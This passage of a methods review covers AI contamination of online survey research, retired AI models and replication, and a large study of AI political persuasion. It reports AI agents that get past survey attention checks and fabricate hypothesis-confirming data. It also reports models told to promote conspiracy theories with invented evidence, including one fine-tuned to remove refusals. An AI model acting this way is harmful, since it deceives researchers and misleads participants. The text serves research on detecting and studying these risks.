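| Sehgal and colleagues, 2022 to 2026 | Prolific | Everything the workers did | Chat histories | 1% of submissions |

Sehgal and colleagues found no detectable trend in workers' use of AI over more than three years, so workers have not simply given it up since 2023. Differences between tasks explain much of the gap on Prolific. Veselovsky and colleagues chose summarising because it is laborious for people and easy for ChatGPT. Many studies instead ask for ratings or choices, and clicking an answer is usually quicker than asking a chatbot for one. Even in the drone survey, the people suspected of using AI finished no faster than the others.

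The drone survey gives the clearest evidence about platforms because it used the same task and detection rule on both MTurk and Prolific. It had only about 50 participants per platform, so the 8% on Prolific is four people, but the gap between the platforms is far too large to be chance. About 41% of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

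Estimates of AI use also depend on the detection method. In a second experiment on Prolific with 720 workers, Veselovsky and colleagues applied three methods to the same summaries. Among workers with no restrictions, the classifier estimated 27.6% AI use, 15.8% of workers admitted to it, and strict rules, such as flagging impossibly fast completion, caught 10.9%. Across the whole experiment, the strict rules caught 31 people, of whom only 11 admitted using AI.

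The same experiment tested ways to prevent AI use. Asking workers directly not to use AI, and showing them the text as an image so they couldn't copy it, reduced the classifier's estimate of AI use to 15.9%. However, workers who received the direct request kept fewer of the important terms in their summaries. When Xu and Malkin disabled pasting on MTurk, 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation.

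### AI agents that take whole surveys

In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood published a paper in *PNAS* about an AI agent that answers surveys by itself. The agent gave coherent answers, kept a consistent identity and got past nearly all existing checks, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026). Such agents can also guess a researcher's hypothesis and produce data that confirm it. The paper showed that this is possible, but not how often it happens.

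In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey from a link is much easier than keeping an account for months on a platform that checks identities and looks for suspicious patterns across studies. They argue that Westwood never tested an agent under those conditions. *PNAS* rejected the reply. One author works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is useful.

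Two audits have since looked for agents on real platforms. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses on MTurk and at most 1% elsewhere. Those MTurk responses looked more like the work of old-fashioned scripts than of modern AI. Prolific paid for the study and made the detector. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports Westwood's objection that outsiders can't verify the result because they can't test the detector.

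The other audit avoids that problem. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) describe their tests, which they first tried on 211 people they watched take the survey in person. In this group, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests that best separated people from agents. The rate was 6% on Prolific, 41% on MTurk and in between on five other platforms. Prolific's rate was not significantly different from the in-person rate, so without the in-person group, it would have been easy to mistake false alarms for agents. Some of the online failures may also have been people who pasted in text.

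One agent passed the tests every time, but its designer knew the tests and had refined it against them. It cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, so it's a poor way to earn money until AI gets cheaper, but the cost wouldn't deter someone who wanted to distort a particular study.

### How contamination changes a result

Suppose a share *c* of the answers comes from AI, and that these answers show no treatment effect because the AI gives the same kind of rating in both groups. If the spread of scores stays the same, the measured effect is

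$$d_{\text{measured}} = (1 - c) \times d_{\text{true}}$$

For a true effect of 0.30, this gives:

| Share of AI answers | Measured effect | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 175 |
| 1% | 0.297 | 178 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 215 |
| 33% | 0.20 | 390 |

At 1% AI use, the difference would be too small to notice. At 33%, a replication with 175 people per group would have only a 47% chance of detecting the effect, so it could easily look like a failure even though the original finding was correct. Asher and colleagues simulated the rate of AI use they had found, about 9%, and estimated that it reduces effects by 10% and increases the sample needed by up to 30%, slightly more than the table suggests.

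AI answers can also make an effect look larger. If they show an effect of their own, the formula becomes

$$d_{\text{measured}} = (1 - c) \times d_{\text{true}} + c \times d_{\text{AI}}$$

An AI that recognised the hypothesis and answered accordingly might show an effect of *d* = 1.0. If 10% of the answers came from such an AI, a true effect of 0.30 would appear as 0.37. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, add that AI answers vary less than people's do. Less variation also makes *d* larger.

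Participants' AI use is a bigger problem when one group uses AI more than the other, perhaps because that group's task involves more writing. The participants whom Asher and colleagues flagged outperformed the rest by up to 1.5 standard deviations. If AI raised scores by that much for 10% of one group and 5% of the other, the groups' averages would differ by 0.075 standard deviations even if the treatment did not otherwise affect scores. Random assignment can't prevent this, because the treatment causes the difference in AI use.

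### When one AI answers another

Long typed conversations are among the tasks most exposed to participants' use of AI. In *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026), Lin rates text-rich tasks as the highest risk and supervised studies as lower risk. In a persuasion experiment, a participant can paste the chatbot's argument into another chatbot and send back the reply. The researchers then have a debate between two AI models and a rating from someone who may have read neither side. This would usually make the chatbot look less persuasive than it is. To prevent this, Costello and colleagues blocked pasting in their second study of conspiracy beliefs.

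In studies that compare AI with human persuaders, the humans may use AI themselves. If half of them did and were as persuasive as the AI, the study would measure only half of the AI's true advantage over unaided humans. In reliance experiments, participants are meant to answer unaided before they see the AI's advice, but they may get that first answer from ChatGPT. The rate at which they switch to the AI's answer would then measure how they choose between two AIs, not whether they give up their own judgement.

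Participants' suspicions about AI can also change a result when nobody has used it. Rilla and colleagues note that people who suspect their partner is an AI may trust it or cooperate with it differently, even if the partner is human. Experiments that vary only the label, such as Tomaino's, work only if participants believe the label "human". As fewer people believe it, the difference between the groups should shrink, and a careful replication could fail for that reason alone.

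People who let AI answer for them can bias surveys of attitudes to AI in particular, because they probably like AI more than most. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.47 among those who failed the tests for AI use and 1.04 among those who passed. MTurk participants gave an average rating of 2.33, compared with 0.86 among in-person participants. After the researchers excluded those who failed, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, and the remaining gap was not significant.

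### Inattentive and practised people

A 2022 paper attributed all but 3% of its responses to bots, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Later papers concluded that most such responses come from people who answer badly. Gordon and colleagues likewise found that differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform mattered several times more than agents or AI help. Differences between platforms predate the current chatbots. In *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (2023), Douglas, Ewell and Brauer found that participants from Prolific and CloudResearch were more likely to pass attention checks and follow instructions than those from MTurk, the survey company Qualtrics or a pool of undergraduates.

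Attentive crowdworkers pose a different problem because they are practised at taking studies. One told Chan and colleagues about seeing the same basic economics questions "a thousand times". Someone with that much experience may recognise a standard attention check, guess the study's purpose, or have recently argued with a persuasive chatbot in another study. A replication on the same platform may also recruit some of the original participants unless the researchers exclude them.

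Crowdworkers also use AI more than most people. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* estimates that roughly 10% of the world's adults used ChatGPT weekly in mid-2025. The figure was 63% among the Prolific workers Sehgal and colleagues surveyed a year later. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the surveyed workers all lived in three rich countries and ChatGPT use was growing. Still, matching a sample to the population by age, sex and education does not make its experience of AI typical. Recruiting unpaid volunteers does not solve the problem either, because the visitors to the conspiracy chatbot's website were even less typical.

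Crowdworkers' experience with AI grows every year. For some participants in January 2024, the conversation about their conspiracy theory may have been their first long exchange with an AI, which would be much rarer now. Even with the original model, a replication team could not recruit people as inexperienced as those of 2024. It can, however, ask participants how often they use AI and check whether the effect is smaller among frequent users. If it is, a weaker result in a later year would be a failure to generalise to more experienced people.

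### Testing ways to screen participants

*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports how Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tested three screening methods. In November 2024, Pew surveyed 11,114 American adults recruited through Lucid, the marketplace that Costello and colleagues had used for one of their samples. Pew turned nobody away, so it could calculate how each method would have affected the same data.

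The trap questions asked about things almost nobody has done, such as visiting the International Space Station, and 10% claimed to have been there. CloudResearch's prescreening service tested people with a few questions and checked their devices before the survey. The third method kept only people whose name and address matched a commercial voter list.

| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter match |
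|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | None | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a problematic written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | Almost unchanged |
| Average advantage of an answer listed first (points) | 7 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Harris's lead over Trump (points) | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

Voter matching made most of the data worse because it removed the more careful respondents. About half the respondents declined to give their name and address, and only 3% of them said yes to at least ten questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed to provide them. The trap questions did about as well as prescreening while removing far fewer people, so many of the people prescreening rejected were probably genuine.

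All three screening methods made the election estimate less accurate. Trump won by about two points, but the sample had too few of his real supporters. Careless respondents had hidden this shortage by disproportionately claiming to have voted for him. Screening can therefore improve the answers in a sample while making it less representative.

Participants who say yes to everything are a particular problem for experiments on rare beliefs. Suppose 5% of a sample hold a belief and another 7% claim every belief they are asked about. About 60% of the apparent believers would then not hold the belief, and if the treatment had no effect on them, a true effect of 0.30 would be measured as 0.12. The conspiracy experiments were partly protected because participants had to describe their theory and their reasons for believing it.

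Trap questions are less useful against AI. A language model can give the expected answer when asked whether it has been to space, and Zhang and colleagues found that some of their tests caught hardly any AI agents. Pew classified only 1% of written answers as probably AI, and these were easy to spot, so its experiment mainly tested methods for catching careless people.

On its page *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, Prolific promises researchers credits worth double the cost of any submission that its own check identifies as an AI agent. It accepts no other evidence, so researchers receive nothing for an agent that gets past the check. The guarantee also excludes people who copy answers from a chatbot, the behaviour that Sehgal and colleagues measured. Prolific has a separate detector for copied answers, but it covers only written answers, and half the assisted submissions involved fixed-format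 answers.

Prolific reports that its check for AI agents is 100% accurate. According to Retraction Watch, the check correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. Even a check that misses 2% of agents would have about an 8% chance of catching all 125. The test also used only five kinds of agent, one of which Prolific built.

A few workers account for most AI-assisted answers, so screening people may be more efficient than screening answers. In *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026) recommend recruiting broadly for a first study and limiting the main study to people who gave good data. Sehgal and colleagues similarly want platforms to combine warning signs from many studies. A replication should select participants the same way as the original study where possible, because people who pass screening are likely to be more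 careful than average, and careful readers may respond differently to an AI's arguments.

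## Retired models and archived snapshots

Model churn, the frequent updating, replacement and retirement of the models that studies use, limits how long anyone can repeat a study exactly. Even if a replication team can recruit new participants, it can't use a commercial AI model that its owner has switched off. On 22 April 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down a group of older models on 23 October. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists gpt-4-0613, gpt-4-1106-preview and gpt-4-turbo, all versions of GPT-4, among them. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of how software developers cope with such shutdowns, calls this the largest notice of its kind to date. Batista (2026), in *Fim de uma era*, reports that OpenAI shut the models down on the planned day.

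OpenAI will also shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December. On 14 October, it announced that it will shut down the August and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, although OpenAI's stated minimum for generally available models is six months unless safety or compliance requires less. All these dates apply to the API, which researchers' own software uses to exchange messages with a model.

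### The layers behind a model's name

Someone who talks to "GPT-4o" is using a combination of several things, most of which can change while the name stays the same.

| Layer | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Product name | GPT-4o in the ChatGPT app | The company |
| Alias (a name that points to whichever version the company chooses) | gpt-4-turbo | The company |
| Dated snapshot | gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | The company, which can also withdraw it |
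| System prompt | An instruction to argue for one side | Researchers in the API, the company in its own app |
| Sampling settings (how much chance affects the choice of words) | Temperature | Researchers, or the company if they accept its default |
| Safety filters | Software that blocks a request or sends it to another model | The company |

OpenAI retires models from the ChatGPT app and the API on different schedules. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, with no change to the API at that time. Researchers whose participants used the app therefore lost access to their model eleven months before those who used the August 2024 version through the API.

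Some papers don't identify the snapshot. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, people chatted with versions of GPT-4 that imitated different personalities. The paper describes the model only as the latest version of GPT-4 in October 2023 and August 2024, and as GPT-4.1 in June 2025. If the three experiments had produced different results, the model would have been one possible reason.

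*Loyalty Capture* (2026) cautions that a recorded model name is no evidence that the weights behind it stayed fixed. Filters add more uncertainty, especially on sensitive subjects. In September 2025, ChatGPT users complained that they had chosen GPT-4o but got replies from a different model when a conversation turned emotional. The head of ChatGPT said this was a safety measure, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI).

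A model's behaviour can change considerably while its name stays the same. In an early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%. It answered 97.6% of opinion-poll questions in March and 22.1% in June, and it directly answered 21% of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. The change in opinion answers matters most for persuasion research, because talking to a chatbot that declines to take a position is different from talking to one that argues for it.

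These drops don't mean that GPT-4 had become less capable. The June version called almost every number in the test composite, and half of them were prime, so it scored about 50%. The share of its programs that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because it had started adding formatting marks around the code. Without the marks, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% in March.

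Chen and colleagues also checked how much of the change could be due to chance. GPT-3.5 changed its answer to 27% of the opinion questions between March and June. When they ran the same version twice, only 2.8% of answers changed in one case and 7.0% in the other. OpenAI has since switched off all four versions in this comparison, so nobody can repeat it through the standard API.

### Studies that have lost their models

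Matching the methods of published experiments to the shutdown dates shows which ones another team can still repeat with the same model.

| Experiment | Model | Shutdown | Is the same model still available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy chatbot (2024), Study 1 | gpt-4-1106-preview | 26 March 2026 | No |
| Conspiracy chatbot (2024), Study 2 | gpt-4-0125-preview | 26 March 2026 | No |
| Debates with GPT-4 | gpt-4-0613 | 23 October 2026 | No |
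| Quiz with paid persuaders | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Between October 2025 and April 2026 | No |
| Follow-up to the quiz | DeepSeek v3 | None, because the weights are public | Yes |
| Misleading AI advisers, fourth experiment | gpt-5-2025-08-07 | 11 December 2026 | Until then |
| Medical advice to the public | GPT-4o, with no version in the main text | 23 October 2026 or 14 January 2027 | Depends on the version |
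| AI that promotes conspiracy theories (2026), Studies 2 and 3 | gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 14 January 2027 | Until then |

OpenAI's records conflict on gpt-4-1106-preview. The April notice scheduled its shutdown for October, but OpenAI also lists it as shut down in March. A user pointed this out in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, and added that the model no longer worked. It is also unclear whether the medical study's model is still available, because the study ran from August to October 2024, when OpenAI offered GPT-4o snapshots from both May and August. The May snapshot is gone, and the August one shuts down in January.

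Two of these retirements made it harder to follow up a correction. Salvi and colleagues corrected their result on personal data in September 2026, less than two months before the model they had used was retired. That left little time for the obvious next step, a larger experiment with the same model. The correction to the original conspiracy study came more than five months after its models were retired.

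Biomedical research has the same problem. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) collected 8,931 mentions of specific models in 5,242 biomedical papers. In 42% of the mentions, the provider had already retired the model when the paper appeared or was due to retire it within two years. The median time from publication to retirement was 538 days, compared with 522 days for the GPT-4 debates.

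### When a substitute model does something else

A team that can't get the original model has to choose another. *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs*, for example, followed the original conspiracy design but used Claude Sonnet 4.0 instead of GPT-4 Turbo. Debunking effects seem to replicate fairly well with a different model, but the effects of persuading people of something false may not, as Costello and colleagues found in their 2026 experiments on AI that promotes conspiracy theories.

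The researchers ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, which meant rating it between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. The researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against the theory. The instructions let the AI invent evidence in every study except Study 3. A separate AI judged whether each conversation had started with a real attempt to persuade in the assigned direction.

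| Model told to promote the theory | Conversations in which it tried | Average change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed (Study 1) | 97% | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o (Study 2) | 97% | +11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments (Study 3) | 85% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Study 4) | 97% | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Study 4) | 88% | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 (Study 4) | 94% | +20.9 |
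| GPT-5.2 (Study 4) | 21% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%. A team that repeated Study 2 with this newer OpenAI model and looked only at the belief ratings would report the opposite effect. Because most participants never received the treatment, this would not be a failed replication. A change in the participants can't explain the reversal, since the other three models raised belief in the same experiment.

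When told to argue against the theory, standard GPT-4o lowered belief by 12.9 points, Claude by 17.1, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. The Gemini figure combines results from Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro because Google upgraded the model during data collection. All these conversations used the companies' default sampling settings, which a later team would have to find out or guess.

Study 3 shows how much a change to the system prompt can matter. Telling GPT-4o to stick to accurate arguments cut the effect of promoting a theory by about two-thirds. Some of the drop came from conversations in which the model ended up arguing the other way. If *k* is the share of conversations in which it followed its instructions, then

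$$\text{average change} = k \times e_{\text{followed}} + (1 - k) \times e_{\text{other}}$$

Here *k* was 0.852. Belief rose by 4.55 points on average but fell by 14.4 points in the conversations where GPT-4o did not promote the theory. That implies a rise of about 7.8 points where it did, well below the 11.9 in Study 2. So the instruction made GPT-4o switch sides more often and made its arguments less persuasive when it didn't switch. The split is approximate because GPT-4o probably switched sides on some kinds of theory more than others. Costello and colleagues also treat all the Study 3 results as exploratory. A team with a substitute model could use the same calculation to tell whether a treatment failed or participants never received it.

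The August 2024 version of GPT-4o also screened participants by classifying whether each person's description showed real uncertainty. After the main conversation, it corrected the false claims that people had just heard. In Study 1, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points and left people 5.8 points less convinced than at the start. From January, GPT-4o's retirement means that even a team that still has the four models from Study 4 will need a substitute for both jobs, and a weaker one could leave participants misinformed.

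Study 1 is also harder to replicate because it used a GPT-4o variant that the research organisation FAR.AI had trained not to refuse requests. Fine-tuned models like this one become unavailable when their base model is retired. In May 2026, OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to organisations that had never used it, so they can't make a replacement.

### Ways to keep an old model usable

The easiest remedy is pinning, which means requesting a dated snapshot instead of an alias and publishing the snapshot's name. This makes an unnoticed change less likely during a study and tells other researchers which version they would need to replicate it. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) found that few studies fixed the exact version, and eight identified the model only as "ChatGPT" or "LLM".

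Pinning a model version doesn't delay its retirement, and the notice can be too short for a replication. Anthropic retired its Claude 3 models on 60 to 114 days' notice, according to *When the Model Retires*. Data collection alone for Salvi and colleagues' preprint ran from December 2023 to February 2024. A team starting from scratch would also need funding, ethical approval and the original software.

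Companies could give researchers access to retired models. OpenAI offers something close to this. After a model is shut down, some developers may be able to arrange "dedicated capacity" (computing power reserved for them) through its sales team, though OpenAI doesn't promise to agree. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company retired that model on 5 January 2026, but 量子位 reports that paying users kept access.

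Anthropic says it retires models because the cost of keeping them available grows roughly in proportion to their number. This is a good reason not to run every old model all the time, but a replication needs the model it used for only a few weeks. A company could bring back its old models for a short, pre-announced period each year at much lower cost. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's terms provide for this.

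Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* commits the company to preserving the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It lists the loss of research on past models among the downsides of retirement, and says Anthropic is exploring whether to keep some past models publicly available. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet model used in the quiz should therefore still exist, but researchers have no right to use it. Campaigners have asked OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights or at least promise not to delete them. 量子位 reports that OpenAI had not replied by October 2026.

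Open-weight models offer much better protection, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run a known version, as *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out. Renting such a model from an online service is less safe. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models in an earlier analysis were no longer available from the services that had hosted them, including a version of Google's Gemma 3, whose weights are public.

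The drawback is that an open model may not be the one a study is about. In the medical experiment, for example, results with Llama 3 can't establish how people did with GPT-4o. Open weights also don't preserve a company's filters or the software around its chatbot. Open models are most useful when the question is about AI persuasion or advice in general.

### What saved transcripts can replace

Researchers can repeat some experiments using saved transcripts, without the model. If all participants read the same AI-written message, that text is the whole treatment, and another team can show it to new participants decades later.

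A conversation can't be reused this way because each reply depends on what the participant has just written. Suppose two people suspect that the moon landings were faked, one because the flag seemed to wave and the other because of radiation in space. A saved reply about the flag wouldn't address the other person's concern about radiation. Matching people by theory therefore wouldn't help much, and 47% of the theories in the 2026 experiments fitted none of the 18 common topics.

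Showing every participant an old transcript would replace the conversation with a fixed message, which is less persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the conversation was 52% more persuasive. If a team replayed transcripts and found a smaller effect, it would not know whether the original study had overestimated the effect or the format had weakened it.

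Transcripts are still worth saving. Researchers can use them to check facts, count claims and find conversations in which the model ignored its instructions. They can also give a new model an old conversation up to a certain point and compare its next reply with the original. This comparison would have revealed GPT-5.2's change of sides before anyone recruited participants, but it can't show how a person would have answered the new reply. *Pairit* (2026) describes a platform for experiments with people and AI that records prompts, model names and outputs. It likewise acknowledges that a replication may still need a model version that other laboratories can't get.

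### Testing the old and new models together

There is a reasonable case against spending money on a model that nobody uses. A government worried about AI persuasion wants to know about current chatbots. If a new model produces the same result as the old one, repeating the study exactly with the old model adds little, because the finding has already held up under a harder test, a change of model.

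If a team repeats a study using only a new model and gets a different result, it can't tell whether the original finding was false or the change of model caused the difference. The old model may be gone by then, so it makes sense to test both while they are available.

This takes an experiment that randomly assigns people from the same pool to the old model, the new model or a control conversation. If *E* is the effect compared with a control group, the difference between the original result and the new one breaks down as follows:

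$$E_{\text{new, now}} - E_{\text{old, then}} = (E_{\text{new, now}} - E_{\text{old, now}}) + (E_{\text{old, now}} - E_{\text{old, then}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of changing the model, which researchers can measure fairly by random assignment. The second bracket is everything else, including differences in participants, the passage of time and any error in the original estimate.

Suppose the original effect was 0.50 and a replication with a new model finds 0.20. If the old model still produces 0.50, the original finding was sound but didn't generalise to the new model. If the old model also produces 0.20, the change of model didn't cause the drop. The original estimate may have been too high, or people may have become harder to persuade.

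The experiment can't fully separate those last two explanations, but it can provide some evidence. When Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments, they found that frequent AI users were harder to persuade than other people. A replication team could therefore check whether the old model still has its original effect on people who rarely use AI. If it does, growing experience with chatbots is a plausible reason for the smaller average effect.

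The main drawback is the sample size required. Detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between two models with 80% power takes about 700 people per model, four times as many as detecting a difference of 0.30. Researchers should also check the transcripts from both groups, because a new model that refuses the task would otherwise look like a poor persuader.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned British adults to different models, including GPT-4o versions from August 2024 and March 2025. The older version moved opinions by 8.6 points and the newer one by 11.8. In a direct comparison, the gap was 3.5 points (*p* < .001). The two versions were thought to be the same size, so the researchers attribute the gap to differences in later training. If a paper named only "GPT-4o", a replicator could not tell which effect to expect.

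A team has until 14 January 2027 to run such an experiment on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o through the standard API. After that, Llama 3, an open-weight model that Bean and colleagues tested alongside GPT-4o, could serve as a partial substitute. Another team could give the same Llama 3 model to new participants and compare it with a current commercial model. If people did as badly with Llama 3 as they did in 2024 but much better with the current model, the improvement would probably come from the model. This is weaker evidence than rerunning GPT-4o, because it assumes that any change in the participants would have affected their use of Llama 3 and GPT-4o equally.

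## Preregistration and shared protocols in a nineteen-model experiment

The comparison of two GPT-4o versions comes from a much larger project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they ran three preregistered survey experiments with British adults from Prolific. The experiments used nineteen AI models to argue about 707 political issues, and software randomly assigned the model, its instructions and any extra training.

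Participants rated their agreement with statements about one issue from 0 to 100 and explained their view in their own words. Most then talked to a model instructed to move them towards a particular position. Conversations could last two to ten turns and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Participants then rated the statements again, and the researchers compared their answers with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

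The sample size of 76,977 in the abstract is the total across the three experiments. The total covers 42,357 different people, many of whom took part more than once, so some participants in the later experiments had already argued with a persuasive AI.

### What the plans fixed in advance

The researchers filed a separate public plan for each experiment and reported which of the article's main analyses followed those plans. To find out whether larger models persuade better, they had planned to estimate each model's effect and fit one line relating the effects to the amount of computing used to train the models. The line rose by 1.59 points for every tenfold increase in computing (interval 1.07 to 2.13).

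They also fitted separate lines for two kinds of model, which they had not planned to do. Among open models that the team had trained for conversation in the same way, a tenfold increase added 1.83 points. Among models that companies had trained by their own undisclosed methods, it added only 0.32, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The idea that size matters less among commercial models depends on this unplanned analysis, and the interval for the difference between the two slopes (−2.72 to −0.11) only just excludes zero. The split is sensible, because a company's largest model may also differ from its smaller ones in training, but a proper test of the idea would register the split as its main analysis.

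Another planned analysis tested whether the instructions that produced the most checkable claims also persuaded people most. The correlation was 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99. The interval is very wide for such a large project because the analysis compares only eight sets of instructions, and recruiting more participants doesn't increase that number.

### What made the models more persuasive

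| Change | Effect before the change (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message it wrote | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| Conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message it wrote | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Open models: a second AI chooses each reply | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Open models: extra training on successful conversations | Not stated | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Instructions to give facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 8.3 | 2.3 |
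| Ten times as much computing in training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Personalisation | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The second AI in the third row is a reward model, which the researchers trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. With this help, a version of Llama small enough to run on a laptop persuaded people at least as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

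For commercial models, the reward model changed persuasion by −0.08 points in the second experiment and +0.80 in the third. Only the +0.80 effect is significant, but the difference between the two effects has a *z* of about 1.7, calculated from the published figures, so the experiments don't clearly disagree. The third experiment also used a partly different set of models and more drafts per reply.

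Personalisation had a small but precisely measured effect. The researchers tried giving the model each participant's rating and reasons, training it on conversations that included personal details, and having the reward model take such details into account. The average gain was 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any experiment. The width of that interval suggests that a study would need roughly 44,000 conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small. The study of debates with GPT-4 had 900 participants and could have detected only a far larger effect.

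A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained among participants who answered a follow-up. Persuasion also came with lower accuracy. A fact-checking AI rated 62% of claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o as accurate when the model was instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions.

Two percentages in the accepted manuscript don't match the numbers beside them. Hackenburg and colleagues report that conversation made GPT-4o 41% more persuasive than its written message, but a gain of 2.94 points over 6.1 is 48%. The 41% may come from a slightly different comparison. They also report that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training produced a 26.1-point shift among people who had disagreed, 74.3% more than the average of 15.2, but the increase is about 72%. The preprint gave 26.5 points, which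 does match 74.3%, so they probably updated one number and forgot the other. Neither error affects a conclusion. Preregistration can't catch mistakes like these, but anyone can check the figures against the public data and code.

### Why many models and issues are better than one

A study of one chatbot on one issue can measure that chatbot's effect on that issue very precisely and still be a poor guide to AI persuasion in general. Suppose the true effect varies between issues with a standard deviation of τ, and a study has *n* people per group, spread over *k* issues. If the issues are a random draw from those the claim covers, the standard error of the average effect across all such issues is roughly

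$$SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{n} + \frac{\tau^2}{k}}$$

Recruiting more people shrinks only the first term. With τ = 0.15, the formula gives:

| People per group | Issues | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 20,000 | 700 | 0.01 |

Testing 200 people per group spread over ten issues supports a claim about political issues in general better than testing 20,000 who all discuss the same issue. Likewise, testing several models better supports a claim about models in general, and testing them side by side also separates the effect of changing the model from the effects of changing the participants or the procedure.

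How far the result generalises depends on which issues and models the researchers chose. They took 10 issues from YouGov polls and compiled the other 697 from topics on YouGov's website and suggestions by GPT-4o, which they then filtered. The filter removed YouGov topics about individual people, so the experiments are a better guide to arguments about policy than to arguments about candidates. The models also vary less than nineteen unrelated models would. Nine of the thirteen in the first experiment belong to one family, Alibaba's Qwen1.5, and two of the nineteen are versions of GPT-4o. For a claim about AI models in general, the effective number of models (*k*) is therefore well below 19.

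All participants were English-speaking adults in one country who had signed up to the same platform. Hackenburg and colleagues expect the ranking of instructions and training methods to carry over to other people better than the effect sizes, because earlier research found that effects in crowdworker samples correlate strongly with those in representative ones. Weighting their sample to match the British population by age, sex and education made little difference, and it could not correct for crowdworkers' unusual experience of AI.

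### Whether other researchers work this way

Collins says he has read hundreds of papers on people and AI, looking for ideas to use in financial decision-making, and found hardly any preregistration and many experiments with too few participants. When he emailed authors for their data and materials, about a fifth, mostly in economics, management or business schools, sent them within a day. Most of the others never replied.

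He partly blames the conferences. When he wrote in June 2025, CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, "strongly encouraged" authors to provide materials for reproducing their work, but under the heading "Optional". The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes CHI's papers, had a similar policy, as did a conference on intelligent user interfaces and NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

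Collins estimated that fewer than 10% of the papers he chose for their practical use had open data. Nobody can check this estimate because he did not publish a list of the papers, but data sharing is also uncommon in systematic counts.

*Changes in Research Ethics, Openness, and Transparency in Empirical Studies* (Salehzadeh Niksirat, Goswami and colleagues, 2023) scored random samples of 118 papers from CHI 2017 and 127 from CHI 2022 on 45 criteria. The 2022 papers did better on 18 of the criteria, including 10 of the 17 on transparency. Collins, by contrast, saw no trend toward improvement.

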